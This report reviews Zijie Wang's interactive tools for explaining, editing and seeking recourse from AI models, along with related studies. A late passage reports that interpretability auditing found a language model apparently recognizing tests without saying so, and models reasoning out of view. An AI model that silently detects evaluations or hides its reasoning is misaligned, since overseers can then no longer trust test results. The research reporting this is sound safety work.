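# Zijie J. Wang's interactive tools for responsible and interpretable AI

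## The dissertation and its three aims: explain, guide and democratize

Zijie (Jay) Wang is a computer scientist who builds open-source, browser-based tools that let people see how machine learning models work and change what they do. He earned his PhD at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2024 under Polo Chau, whose group combines machine learning with data visualization. His Bluesky profile lists earlier internships at Google, Apple and Microsoft Research. He defended his thesis on July 26, 2024, and announced on his homepage on August 13 that he was starting as a safety researcher at OpenAI. In 2025 SIGCHI, the largest association of researchers and practitioners in human-computer interaction, gave the thesis one of its five Outstanding Dissertation Awards, according to Georgia Tech's *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization*.

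Wang (2024), in *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, argues that the opacity of AI models leaves both their developers and the people affected by their predictions "powerless" to align the models with their values. Understanding a model is not always enough, since a person refused a loan might understand the lender's model perfectly and still have no way to change the result. The dissertation therefore pairs its first aim, to explain AI to everyone, with a second, to guide AI with human values, so that people can act on what they understand. Its third aim is to democratize human-centered AI by bringing such methods into ordinary use.

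Each aim has its own tools, and Wang pairs most of them with an audience in a September 2024 talk, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Web-Based Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*. For the first aim, explaining AI, CNN Explainer teaches novices how one kind of neural network works, WizMap helps practitioners explore what a model has learned, and DiffusionDB gives policymakers and developers a record of how people use an image generator. For the second, guiding AI, GAM Changer lets domain experts such as physicians correct a model by hand, and GAM Coach suggests changes that would get a rejected applicant a different decision. The dissertation's main example of the third, democratizing, is Farsight, which warns people of possible harms while they write prompts for a new AI application.

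Wang's first aim, to explain, includes what the field calls interpretability, which means both the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its predictions and the methods for achieving this. The aim also includes teaching how a whole class of models works, as CNN Explainer does.

### What CNN Explainer shows a beginner

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the one before. To find out what makes CNNs hard to learn, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) began work on *CNN Explainer* by interviewing four university instructors and surveying 19 people who had already studied CNNs. Nine of the 19 had difficulty connecting the mathematics inside a layer to the structure of the whole network, one more than named the next most common difficulty. Earlier teaching tools tended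 to show only the mathematics or only the structure. Ten of the 19 were PhD students, and all had got through the subject, so the survey missed anyone who gave up on it.

The tool runs a small network, trained to sort pictures into ten everyday classes such as espresso, koala and school bus. It gets about 71% of test images right. A learner works down through it in stages:

1. The opening view lays out the network from left to right. Each neuron appears as a small heatmap of its output, and hovering over one draws lines back to the neurons that feed it.
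2. Clicking a neuron in a convolutional layer expands that part of the picture and fades the rest. A kernel, which is a small grid of learned weights, slides across each of the input maps and produces one intermediate map per input. The network adds these maps together with a constant, the bias, to get the neuron's output.
3. A further click opens the arithmetic. The learner moves the kernel to any position and sees the actual pixel values multiplied by the actual weights and summed into a single number. Similar views cover ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.
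4. At the output end, the tool unrolls the last stack of maps (13 × 13 × 10, or 1,690 numbers) into one long line, a step that courses often skip. Weighted sums of those numbers give one score per class, and the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The formulas for convolution and softmax deliberately come last, after learners have gone through the network's larger structure. The surrounding layers stay faintly visible, so learners can always see where the multiplication on screen fits in the network. Because the network runs live, learners can also upload their own pictures and watch every activation map change.

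### From enjoyment to measured learning

Wang's team tested the tool with 16 students, 14 of them in graduate school, in video sessions of about 50 minutes. Each student heard a five-minute introduction to CNNs and a three-minute tutorial on the tool, then explored it freely while thinking aloud. Wang lists their average ratings in the talk, on a seven-point scale: 6.88 for enjoyable, 6.37 for both "helped me to learn" and intending to use it again, 6.25 for easy to use, and 5.94 for easy to understand.

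The observations are more informative than the scores. Nine of the 16 participants said without being asked that they liked moving between the overview and the arithmetic. Animation was the best-rated feature, but students who watched the sliding kernel did not report understanding convolution until they had read the annotations or opened the formula. Wang and colleagues suggest that the animation helps people check an idea they have already formed, but say only a controlled experiment could test this. Less experienced participants wanted more guidance at the start. Several could follow each operation without seeing its purpose, and one said of the layers, "I don't know why we compute them."

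The study did not measure learning. It had no quiz or comparison group, and students who have just enjoyed an hour with a researcher's tool may well rate it generously. The paper recommends quantitative follow-up.

Wang also co-authored a successor, *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same design to the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The tool runs GPT-2, a small early language model, in the browser. A user types a phrase and sees it split into tokens (words or pieces of words), pass through the layers as colored bands, and come out as a list of probabilities for the next token. A slider sets the temperature, which people often describe as a "creativity" control. In one example, the most likely next word has a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one, with the difference spread over the other candidates.

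For the full version of the work, published at the CHI conference in 2026, the team randomly assigned 90 non-experts to the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video series, with the last two trimmed to the relevant material. After studying for up to 45 minutes, everyone took the same closed-book quiz of seven questions. The tool's users answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). These tests were one-sided, so they tested only for an advantage to the tool, but doubling the p-value still leaves it under the usual 0.05. The pattern of gains was also roughly what one would expect if interaction helped people learn. The gains were clearest on how the model picks its next word and on the overall architecture, though on each topic they were clear against only one of the other two groups. Scores were lower on the one component that had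 no interactive display.

The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but did worse on the quiz. So in the earlier study, users could have learned a lot or fairly little from CNN Explainer, even with a self-rating like its 6.37 for "helped me to learn".

This study has limits too. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of 128 initial participants for failing checks on attention or time spent, so the result applies to motivated learners. Two of the three instructors who set the learning objectives and helped review the quiz were also co-authors. Participants took the quiz right after the session, so it didn't measure what they remembered later.

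### Explaining use, representations and training data

A policymaker can understand a model's architecture and still know little about what people do with it. For *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected evidence of how people used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They scraped its official public Discord server, where early users typed prompts to a bot, and released 14 million images with 1.8 million unique prompts and the settings behind each image, totaling 6.5 terabytes. Over 65,000 of the images came from prompts containing "Donald Trump" and over 48,000 from prompts containing "Joe Biden". Some prompts asked for politicians in handcuffs, sexualized images of female celebrities, or scientists putting microchips into a vaccine. The name counts don't measure harm, since a prompt can mention a president innocently. The users were also probably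 enthusiasts who had the model before its public release. The safety labels are weak, since the classifier that flags sexual images caught only about 30% of them in the team's own check. Other researchers have still used the data. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) draws on all 1.8 million prompts to study gender, and its findings suggest a demand among users for stereotyped depictions of men and women.

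A collection of that size is too big to read, but WizMap lets people view all of it at once. Models represent a text or image as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and similar items get similar lists. In *WizMap*, Wang, Hohman and Chau (2023) flatten these lists into points on a plane that users can explore like an online map. The software divides the plane into four squares, each of those into four more, and so on, then labels each square with the words that distinguish it from the others. Zooming in replaces broad labels with local ones. Labeling 1.8 million prompts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a laptop. When they laid DiffusionDB's prompts over its images, a "movie" cluster among the prompts thinned out among the images while an "art portrait" cluster appeared, which might mean that the model struggled with photorealistic faces. This is a hypothesis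 based on viewing the map, and flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can distort distances. The paper illustrates the tool with hypothetical users and leaves a study with real ones to future work.

*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also helps developers, in this case by tracing a language model's output to the training examples behind it. It is for developers who have fine-tuned a model, that is, trained an existing model further on their own data. The developer highlights a phrase in the model's answer. For each training example, the software estimates how giving it more weight during fine-tuning would have changed the phrase's probability, then lists the examples that would have raised or lowered it most. In the paper's main scenario, a model fine-tuned on disaster news sometimes generates the claim that directed-energy weapons caused the 2023 Hawaii wildfires. The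 top-scoring example is a social media post spreading that conspiracy theory. The fictional developer deletes the post, adds reliable articles, retrains the model and gets accurate answers. Because she makes both changes at once, the scenario cannot show whether the post caused the error, and the paper reports no user study.

Shorter papers on Transformer Explainer and LLM Attributor appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, but both projects began at Georgia Tech, which the 2026 paper still lists as Wang's affiliation. In March 2026, dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed no papers from his time at OpenAI. His public research record so far is therefore essentially his doctoral work and its continuations.

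### Generalized additive models

CNN Explainer shows every number in a small network. Even so, when one participant uploaded his own photo and the network classified it as espresso, he had to search back through the heatmaps for a reason. Each weight in a neural network contributes to many predictions, and no single weight represents anything a person would recognize. The tools under the second aim avoid this problem by working with a different kind of model.

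A glass-box model is simple enough in structure that a person can read its full workings directly, whereas a black-box model needs some separate method to explain it afterwards. The glass-box model that matters here is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input feature. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, the paper that introduces GAM Changer, write it as

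g(y) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here x1 to xk are the features, such as a person's age or income, and y is the quantity to predict. The sum starts from the intercept β0, a constant. Each f is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. The link function g relates the sum to the prediction, and its form depends on the task. For predicting a number, g changes nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is the logit, so the sum is in log-odds and the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)).

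An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GAM whose shape functions come from boosted decision trees, which are many small trees, each trained to correct the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Training produces a lookup table for each feature that divides the feature's range into bins and gives each bin one score, so the shape function's curve looks like a staircase.

Take an invented lender whose EBM predicts whether to approve a loan from three features. All the numbers below are made up.

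| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | – | −0.5 |
| Income | $48,000 | +0.4 |
| Debt as a share of income | 32% | −0.9 |
| Length of credit history | 12 years | +0.6 |
| Sum | | −0.4 |

A sum of −0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 40%, so a lender with a cutoff of 50% would refuse the loan. The table shows that the reason is mostly debt. If a debt share of 24% scores −0.1, an applicant who paid down to that level would reach a sum of +0.4, or about 60%, and get the loan. Alternatively, the lender might decide that −0.9 is too harsh and overwrite it, which would change the prediction for every applicant in that bin and no one else.

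Contributions add up in log-odds, so an increase of 0.8 that raises this applicant from 40% to 60% would raise someone already at 88% only to 94%. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features, so changing one feature in these models can alter another's contribution.

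## Interpretability as a basis for action: editing a model with GAM Changer

Model editing means changing a trained model's parameters by hand so that its behavior fits human knowledge or values, as when a lender overwrites one score in an EBM's lookup table. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang and colleagues argue that interpretability should lead to this kind of action, and that few researchers have studied how it can. Their main example is a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, a co-author, had reported with other researchers in 2015 that the model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for those without. Doctors had probably treated asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might turn away patients with asthma, who looked safe only because earlier patients had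 received that care.

The argument for building an editing tool has four premises:

1. People can find harmful patterns in a model by looking at explanations of it.
2. Such a pattern can be true of the training data, so making the model more accurate will not remove it.
3. Domain experts such as physicians can recognize the pattern as harmful, but often can't write the code to change it.
4. In a glass-box model, an editor can see everything that an edit changes.

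If all four hold, experts should be able to edit glass-box models directly. Wang built GAM Changer for this purpose with Alex Kale, a fellow intern at Microsoft Research, and seven other researchers and physicians.

### How an edit works

The user loads a trained GAM and a sample of data for checking its performance. GAM Changer draws one shape function at a time, and the user drags a box around the bins that look wrong. With a toolbar, the user can then move the scores of those bins up or down, draw a straight line from one end of the selection to the other, copy the score at either end to all the selected bins, or delete the effect by setting every score to zero. Zero means an average contribution, because the tool centers each curve first.

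The monotonicity tool makes the selected scores only rise, or only fall, while changing them as little as possible. It uses isotonic regression, which looks for the rising scores z that minimize

Σ n_b (z_b − s_b)²

Here s_b is the original score of bin b and n_b is the number of people in it. The table shows the result for four invented bins, with a straight line for comparison.

| Bin | People | Original score | Monotonicity tool | Straight line |
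|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The only problem in the original scores is the drop from 0.5 to 0.3. The tool replaces both with their weighted average, (10 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.35. That is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the other scores don't have to change. The straight line also rises, but it moves the bin with the most people much further from its original score.

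After each change, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy. The user can check it for everyone in the sample, for the people in the selected bins, or for a subgroup such as women. A separate panel shows who the edit affects. For each feature, the software measures the distance between the proportions among the affected people and those in all the training data by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. It lists the features with the largest distances first. If women made up 50% of all patients but 70% of those affected, the distance for sex would be √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

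The user then commits the edit (the term comes from Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code). GAM Changer saves a snapshot of the model with a timestamp and an automatic description. The user can add the reason for the change or go back to an earlier version. Before saving the finished model, the user must examine and confirm every edit.

### The pneumonia and sepsis models

Wang's team tried GAM Changer on the pneumonia model, which uses 46 features and data on 14,199 patients. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, is 0.853. Predicted risk generally rises with age, but past 100 it drops sharply to the level of patients decades younger. People who live that long might be unusually hardy, or the drop might come from a few outliers. The physicians did not want to deny care to people over 100 without better evidence, so the team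 gave them the same score as slightly younger patients.

The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and made the model wrongly predict that two survivors would die. Because it affected so few patients, overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, even though accuracy among those affected fell by about seven percentage points. The affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. The sample came from the training data, so these figures don't show how the edited model would perform on new patients.

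The team also smoothed out a jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87 and removed asthma's effect on the score. Wang and colleagues call the asthma edit conservative, because patients with asthma should arguably have an above-average risk.

The sepsis model uses data from 26,564 children at a large hospital. It predicts whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so it learns doctors' decisions, including mistaken ones. For example, predicted risk dipped slightly at temperatures of 103–104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so the model would not underestimate these children's risk. They also removed a peak in risk around 96°F because they knew of no physiological reason for it to be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician considered removing unpredictable behaviors from a model "deeply safer."

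For breathing rates above normal, the team used the monotonicity tool because a straight line would have erased a plateau worth keeping at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

Some edits depended on values as well as medical knowledge. Predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, and the physician raised it, although the lowest readings were probably measurement errors. The edit could cause false alarms, but the physician preferred those to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate cancer screening model the other way, because false positives do more harm there.

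The physicians in both cases belonged to the research team. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), which described an early prototype, had the same two co-authors from NYU Langone Health. In the 2022 paper, the researchers said they planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it over time. No later publication appears to report a result, so it is still unknown whether the edits have helped any patients.

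### Testing the premises

Some of the best evidence on whether harmful patterns can be removed without losing accuracy comes from a different group. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, trained an EBM on 15,589 stays at a German hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, then inspected the curves and removed those they judged unsafe or implausible. The final model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 before the inspection and 0.665 for a black-box model. These differences were well within the margin of error. Removing the curves therefore barely changed the AUC, and nobody could have found the problem curves from those scores alone. However,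 the physicians judged the curves by plausibility, and the study did not test whether removing them improved anyone's care.

It is less clear that people need a glass-box model to find flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained four kinds of model on data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a subgroup whose predicted risk was too low. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, although it could only send in made-up patients and read the predictions.

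It also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed their preset test, mostly because the reported step was in the model but was too small to count. Of 601 surprising relationships it found in the unaltered models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs. Many odd patterns in a clinical model may therefore be noise, which gives some support for smoothing them away as the sepsis team did.

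The two medical cases provide little evidence about whether GAM Changer helps experts who can't code. The physician who edited the sepsis model had also trained it. For the pneumonia model, a machine learning researcher operated the tool while a physician advised over a video call. Coding has also become less of a barrier since 2022. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich et al., 2024), which shares two co-authors with GAM Changer, showed that language models can describe, interpret and debug GAMs. A physician could now ask a language model to make the edit, but would still want something like GAM Changer's checks afterwards.

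The claim about seeing an edit's full effect is true of the model's predictions. However, the team trained both medical models with ten terms for pairs of features, so an edit to the age curve would leave any pair term involving age unchanged. The claim doesn't extend to the effect on patients. A doctor who sees a higher score may admit someone who would have recovered at home, and the tool can't show whether that was a good use of the bed.

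### Seven data scientists and a debt curve

Wang and colleagues also ran a study with seven data scientists who already built GAMs at work, four of them in finance. In one-hour sessions, they edited a model that used data from the lender LendingClub to predict whether applicants would repay their loans. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool on average 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding, and all seven gave it a 7 for enjoyment. They had volunteered through the online forum of a GAM software library, so they were probably already keen on this kind of model.

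The participants' accounts of their own jobs are more useful. All of them had seen curves that made no sense, and most already had ways of dealing with them. One removed features after talking to domain experts, and another had an automatic pipeline that smoothed the curves. Two participants in finance had to fix such curves because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and a strange curve produces strange explanations. Removing a feature before training may leave no record of the change, but GAM Changer keeps an edit history. One of the two finance participants especially liked this history, which could serve as a reference when writing documentation for the company's auditors.

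The seven participants disagreed about one curve. The model's score for repaying a loan rises as an applicant's debt goes from 0% to 3% of income, stays level until 8%, and then falls. Five participants thought the initial rise made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. The task list suggested raising the score at the low end anyway, and two of the five did. One wanted the curve to move in a single direction, and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience. The other said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." A third participant was uncomfortable making the change without asking finance experts, and a fourth kept the rise but smoothed out some small bumps.

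These participants mostly agreed on what the curve meant but made different decisions about it. Domain knowledge alone would not have settled the question, because it was partly about how a lender should treat people with no debt, which a tool like GAM Changer leaves to the person editing the model.

One participant felt that it was more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. But the same participant described training several models and choosing among them partly by whether they had learned the expected trends, which is also a human judgment, and a harder one to trace. One advantage of retraining is that the other curves can adjust to the change, whereas a hand edit leaves them as they were. This adjustment could backfire in the asthma case, because if someone dropped asthma from the data and retrained, features that often occur with asthma could pick up part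 of its effect.

Another participant worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." The subgroup metrics, the panel of affected people and the edit history can help an honest user catch a mistake, but they do much less to stop a dishonest one, because the same person makes the edit, writes the reason for it and confirms it. Wang and colleagues admit their safeguards cannot guarantee that users won't overfit the model, introduce harmful bias or manipulate predictions on purpose. They call for guidelines and for research on how to audit and regulate model editing.

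### Does the argument carry over to neural networks?

In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for interpretability research as a whole. They count work as actionable if its findings lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

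Orgad and colleagues are writing about neural networks, but their two dimensions, concreteness and validation, fit GAM Changer well enough. The tool is about as concrete as it could be, since every edit specifies particular bins and their new scores. Its validation is weaker. The medical cases show how edits change predictions, and the user study shows that seven people liked making them, but neither shows better medical care or fairer lending. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with simpler alternatives. For GAM Changer, an obvious one is retraining the model with a rule that a given curve may only rise, which the 2022 paper does not test.

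Neural networks are harder to edit. Wang and colleagues note that people can change only a small part of a network's behavior, probably with unknown side effects. Orgad and colleagues add that prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability-based methods did on the AxBench benchmark. Someone who wants to change a language model's behavior may not need to understand how it works.

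Developers can also correct a model from the outside by adding a function to its log-odds, which is how Liu and Yang planted flaws in their models. Editing a shape function in a GAM is mathematically the same. But in a neural network, the effect of age can vary from patient to patient, so a correction that depends only on age might fix the average and still be wrong for many individuals.

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a tool closer to GAM Changer. It summarizes a small neural network as a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no rules. People edit the rules, and the software converts the edited rules back into a network. CoExplain can also suggest better cutoffs or a different structure. The researchers randomly assigned 43 people from a university to read the rules, edit them by hand, or edit them with suggestions. They trained the network on one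 part of the data and gave participants rules from another part so that the participants and the model would disagree.

| Average accuracy | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the kind of data the network had learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| On the kind of data behind the participants' rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

Editing moved the model toward what the participants had learned and away from its original data. This is an improvement only if what they had learned is more accurate than that data. The physicians had a specific reason to think the asthma pattern was misleading, but in this experiment neither part of the data was more correct than the other. People who edited also got better at predicting the model's answers. On a heart disease task, without the rules in front of them, those who edited by hand predicted 89.2% of the answers correctly,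 compared with 60.5% for those who had only read. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the editors were predicting a model they had partly written.

In a simulation, fine-tuning needed 148 labeled examples to match CoExplain. Chen and colleagues estimate that labeling them would take a person about 16 minutes, compared with an average of 3.4 minutes for editing. But their networks had only about 150 neurons and used four or five features, so the result doesn't show that editing would beat fine-tuning in a language model.

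In large models, interpretability may be more useful for finding what to change than for changing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic for translating a language model's internal activity into text. The researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model appeared to recognize a test without saying so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from fully explaining how networks work and toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss problems.

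## Action by the person judged: changing a decision with GAM Coach

GAM Changer gives control to the people who run a model. Someone whose loan application the model has refused can't edit the model, and instead needs to know what they could change about the application to get a different decision. Telling people this is called algorithmic recourse. The advice usually comes from a counterfactual example, a slightly altered version of the person's data for which the model gives a different output. For instance, a lender might tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if they had asked for $9,000 less and had a mortgage instead of renting.

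Advice on how to get a loan is useless if the applicant can't follow it. Few renters, for example, can take out a mortgage just to get some other loan. Earlier researchers tried to avoid useless advice by keeping the list of changes short, offering several plans, or sorting features in advance by how easily people can change them. In *GAM Coach*, Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) argue that developers can't determine in advance which advice is actionable, because that depends on the person receiving it and can change over time. Their tool therefore lets applicants say what they can and can't change. Wang built it with Polo Chau and with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research.

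### How the tool finds a plan

GAM Coach works with EBMs, whose lookup tables give each bin of each feature a fixed score. A change to an application affects the prediction only if it moves some feature into a different bin, so the number of possible changes is finite. For each bin b of each feature i, the software creates a yes/no variable v_ib, which is 1 if the plan moves the feature into that bin and 0 if it doesn't. It also calculates how much score the move would gain (g_ib) and how much it would cost (d_ib). It then looks for the plan with the smallest total cost,

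Σ d_ib v_ib

that meets two conditions:

- Σ g_ib v_ib ≥ −S, where S is the applicant's current score. A refused applicant has a negative score, and the gains must bring it up to at least zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.
- Σ_b v_ib ≤ 1 for each feature i, since nobody can have two incomes or two loan amounts at once.

If the model has terms for pairs of features, the software adds a correction whenever a plan changes both features in a pair. The result is an integer linear program, a standard kind of problem that existing solvers can solve with a guarantee that no better solution exists.

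How useful that guarantee is depends on how realistic the costs are. For a numerical feature, the default cost is the size of the change divided by a measure of how much the feature varies in the training data. For a categorical feature, such as home ownership, moving to a common category costs less than moving to a rare one. Neither formula accounts for how hard the change would be for a particular applicant.

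The applicant can correct this in three ways. The first is to rate how hard a feature is to change, which multiplies its costs by 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 1 for "neutral", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". A rating of "impossible" makes the cost infinite, so the software drops the feature's variables. The second is to set an acceptable range for a feature, which removes the bins outside it. The third is to limit the number of changed features to p, which adds the constraint Σ v_ib ≤ p.

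A hypothetical applicant has a score of −0.6 and so needs to gain at least 0.6. The available changes are a smaller loan, lower credit utilization (the share of available credit in use), and a switch from renting to a mortgage.

| Plan | Gain | Cost | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan | 0.7 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Lower credit utilization | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Home ownership | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| Utilization and home ownership | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
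| Smaller loan and utilization | 1.1 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Smaller loan and home ownership | 1.2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| All three | 1.6 | 1.9 | Yes |

The easiest plan that works is to lower utilization and change home ownership, with a difficulty of 0.9. If the applicant marks home ownership as impossible, lowering utilization alone isn't enough, and the easiest plan becomes a smaller loan, at 1.0. A cap of one changed feature also makes the smaller loan the easiest plan. If the applicant rates changing the loan amount as "easy", the smaller loan's difficulty drops to 0.5, making it the easiest plan overall. An applicant who rules out both a mortgage and a smaller loan has no plan left.

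GAM Coach shows five plans at a time. It finds them by solving the problem repeatedly, excluding earlier answers each time. On 378 rejected LendingClub applications, its best plans changed 2.2 features on average, while two general-purpose methods changed more than ten. Users can also drag a slider to try a different value for any feature and see how the model's score changes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional applicant, Eve. One of the first plans the tool suggests cuts her loan from $15,000 to $9,000 and makes two other changes. Eve sets a minimum of $12,000 and asks for at most two changes. She also marks getting a mortgage as "very easy" because she and her partner are moving into a newly bought condo next month, which the tool could not have learned from the bank's data. The tool then finds a plan in which she gets the mortgage and borrows only about $200 less.

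### A receipt for the bank's promise

Once Eve has a plan she likes, she can download a recourse receipt. Sandra Wachter and other researchers proposed such a document in 2017 as a contract in which the bank guarantees approval if the applicant makes the listed changes. GAM Coach was the first tool to produce one. The receipt is a text file with the time, the applicant's original data, the chosen plans and a hash of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model's scores. The bank signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the bank issued the receipt, and the bank can reject forgeries.

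A signature proves that the bank made the promise, but only a contract or the law could oblige the bank to keep it. The demonstration runs entirely in the user's browser, but a real bank would have to sign receipts on its own server, because anyone who obtained the private key could forge approvals.

### What people chose in the study

Wang's team recruited 50 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed responses from the 41 who answered at least half of a short quiz about the tool correctly. Participants pretended to be rejected LendingClub loan applicants and used GAM Coach until they found at least one plan they would be happy with. Thirty-three chose plans shaped by their own preferences, and eight chose default plans.

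Participants in the study chose a personalized plan 80% of the time, but this is weaker evidence for personalization than it looks. The typical participant went through three rounds of five plans, and only the first round ignored preferences, so a random pick from those 15 plans would be personalized about two-thirds of the time. However, most participants continued past the first round, though they were free to stop. Some may have continued because they were dissatisfied, but at least one just wanted to look around.

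Participants' ratings of individual features are better evidence. Of the 63 plans they chose, six came with a rating of "very easy" for changing the loan amount and nine with "impossible", so no single default difficulty could suit both groups. One participant rejected a plan to earn more, commenting, "My income is fixed."

Seven participants reported counterintuitive advice. One received a plan to ask for $13 more and another plan to ask for $1,613 less. Another participant found that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvement, and couldn't see why the purpose should matter. These reports show that people without training can find suspicious patterns in a model, which its developers could then trace to a curve and fix with a tool like GAM Changer. The team had asked participants to look out for strange plans, so the study doesn't measure how often applicants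 would notice one unprompted.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated GAM Coach 5.02 on average for ease of use, 4.90 for ease of understanding and 5.07 for enjoyment. The data scientists who tried GAM Changer found that tool easier to use, but they already knew this kind of model. One GAM Coach user said it would have taken much longer to learn without the tutorials, which some applicants refused by a bank might not watch.

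Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people playing a role may not behave like real applicants, who would have to live with the plan they chose. The study also had no control group, so it can't show whether people would do better with GAM Coach than with, say, a plain list of 15 varied plans. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared an interface modeled on GAM Coach with one that asks people to rate each plan and learns their preferences from the answers. It found no statistically significant differences, but with 12 participants it could have detected only very large ones. Some participants enjoyed the extra control of the GAM Coach version, while one said it "took too much time and confused me."

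### Do preferences differ as much as Wang claims?

A plan is usually judged by how close it is to the applicant's current situation. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested with 362 participants whether a shorter distance makes people more willing to accept a plan. According to Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, distance and willingness turned out to be unrelated.

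Choudhury and colleagues then tested personal preferences directly in a pilot with 20 people. The researchers set the difficulty weight of each feature themselves, and offered participants a choice between a plan that scored well on those weights and one that was closer to the applicant's current situation. Participants chose the first plan only 36% of the time. The researchers' guesses about difficulty were therefore worse than no guess, which is roughly what one would expect from Wang's argument.

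In the main study, 41 people each compared 25 pairs of plans, and the researchers estimated a personal set of weights from each person's choices. In a second session, participants chose the plan that fitted their own weights over the one with the smaller unweighted distance 80.2% of the time. In the first session, when the alternative to the closer plan fitted a general ranking from the pilot, most participants chose it only 40–60% of the time. Many also had firm limits. One said that raising their income by more than 20% would mean changing jobs. These findings support both GAM Coach's difficulty ratings and its acceptable ranges. Many participants were recruited through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and, as in Wang's study, they were imagining their loan applications. The result is still considerably stronger evidence than the 33 out of 41 in Wang's study because each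 choice was between two specific plans.

When a plan has to respect a person's limits, though, there may be no plan that works. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, simulated loan applicants who could change between one and four features. They searched exhaustively for plans, using the exact rules of the simulated world, and counted a plan as successful only if it changed the decision and led to a plausible profile, meaning one at least as common in the data as the applicant's original profile.

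| Features the applicant could change | Applicants with a successful plan |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

When the simulated applicants ranked the four features by difficulty without ruling any out, the success rate stayed at 95.9%, but between 39% and 49% of them got a plan that involved their least preferred feature. An applicant using GAM Coach therefore has reason to mark a feature "impossible" only if they really can't change it. GAM Coach doesn't check for plausibility, so it would probably return an unrealistic plan in some cases where the exhaustive search found none.

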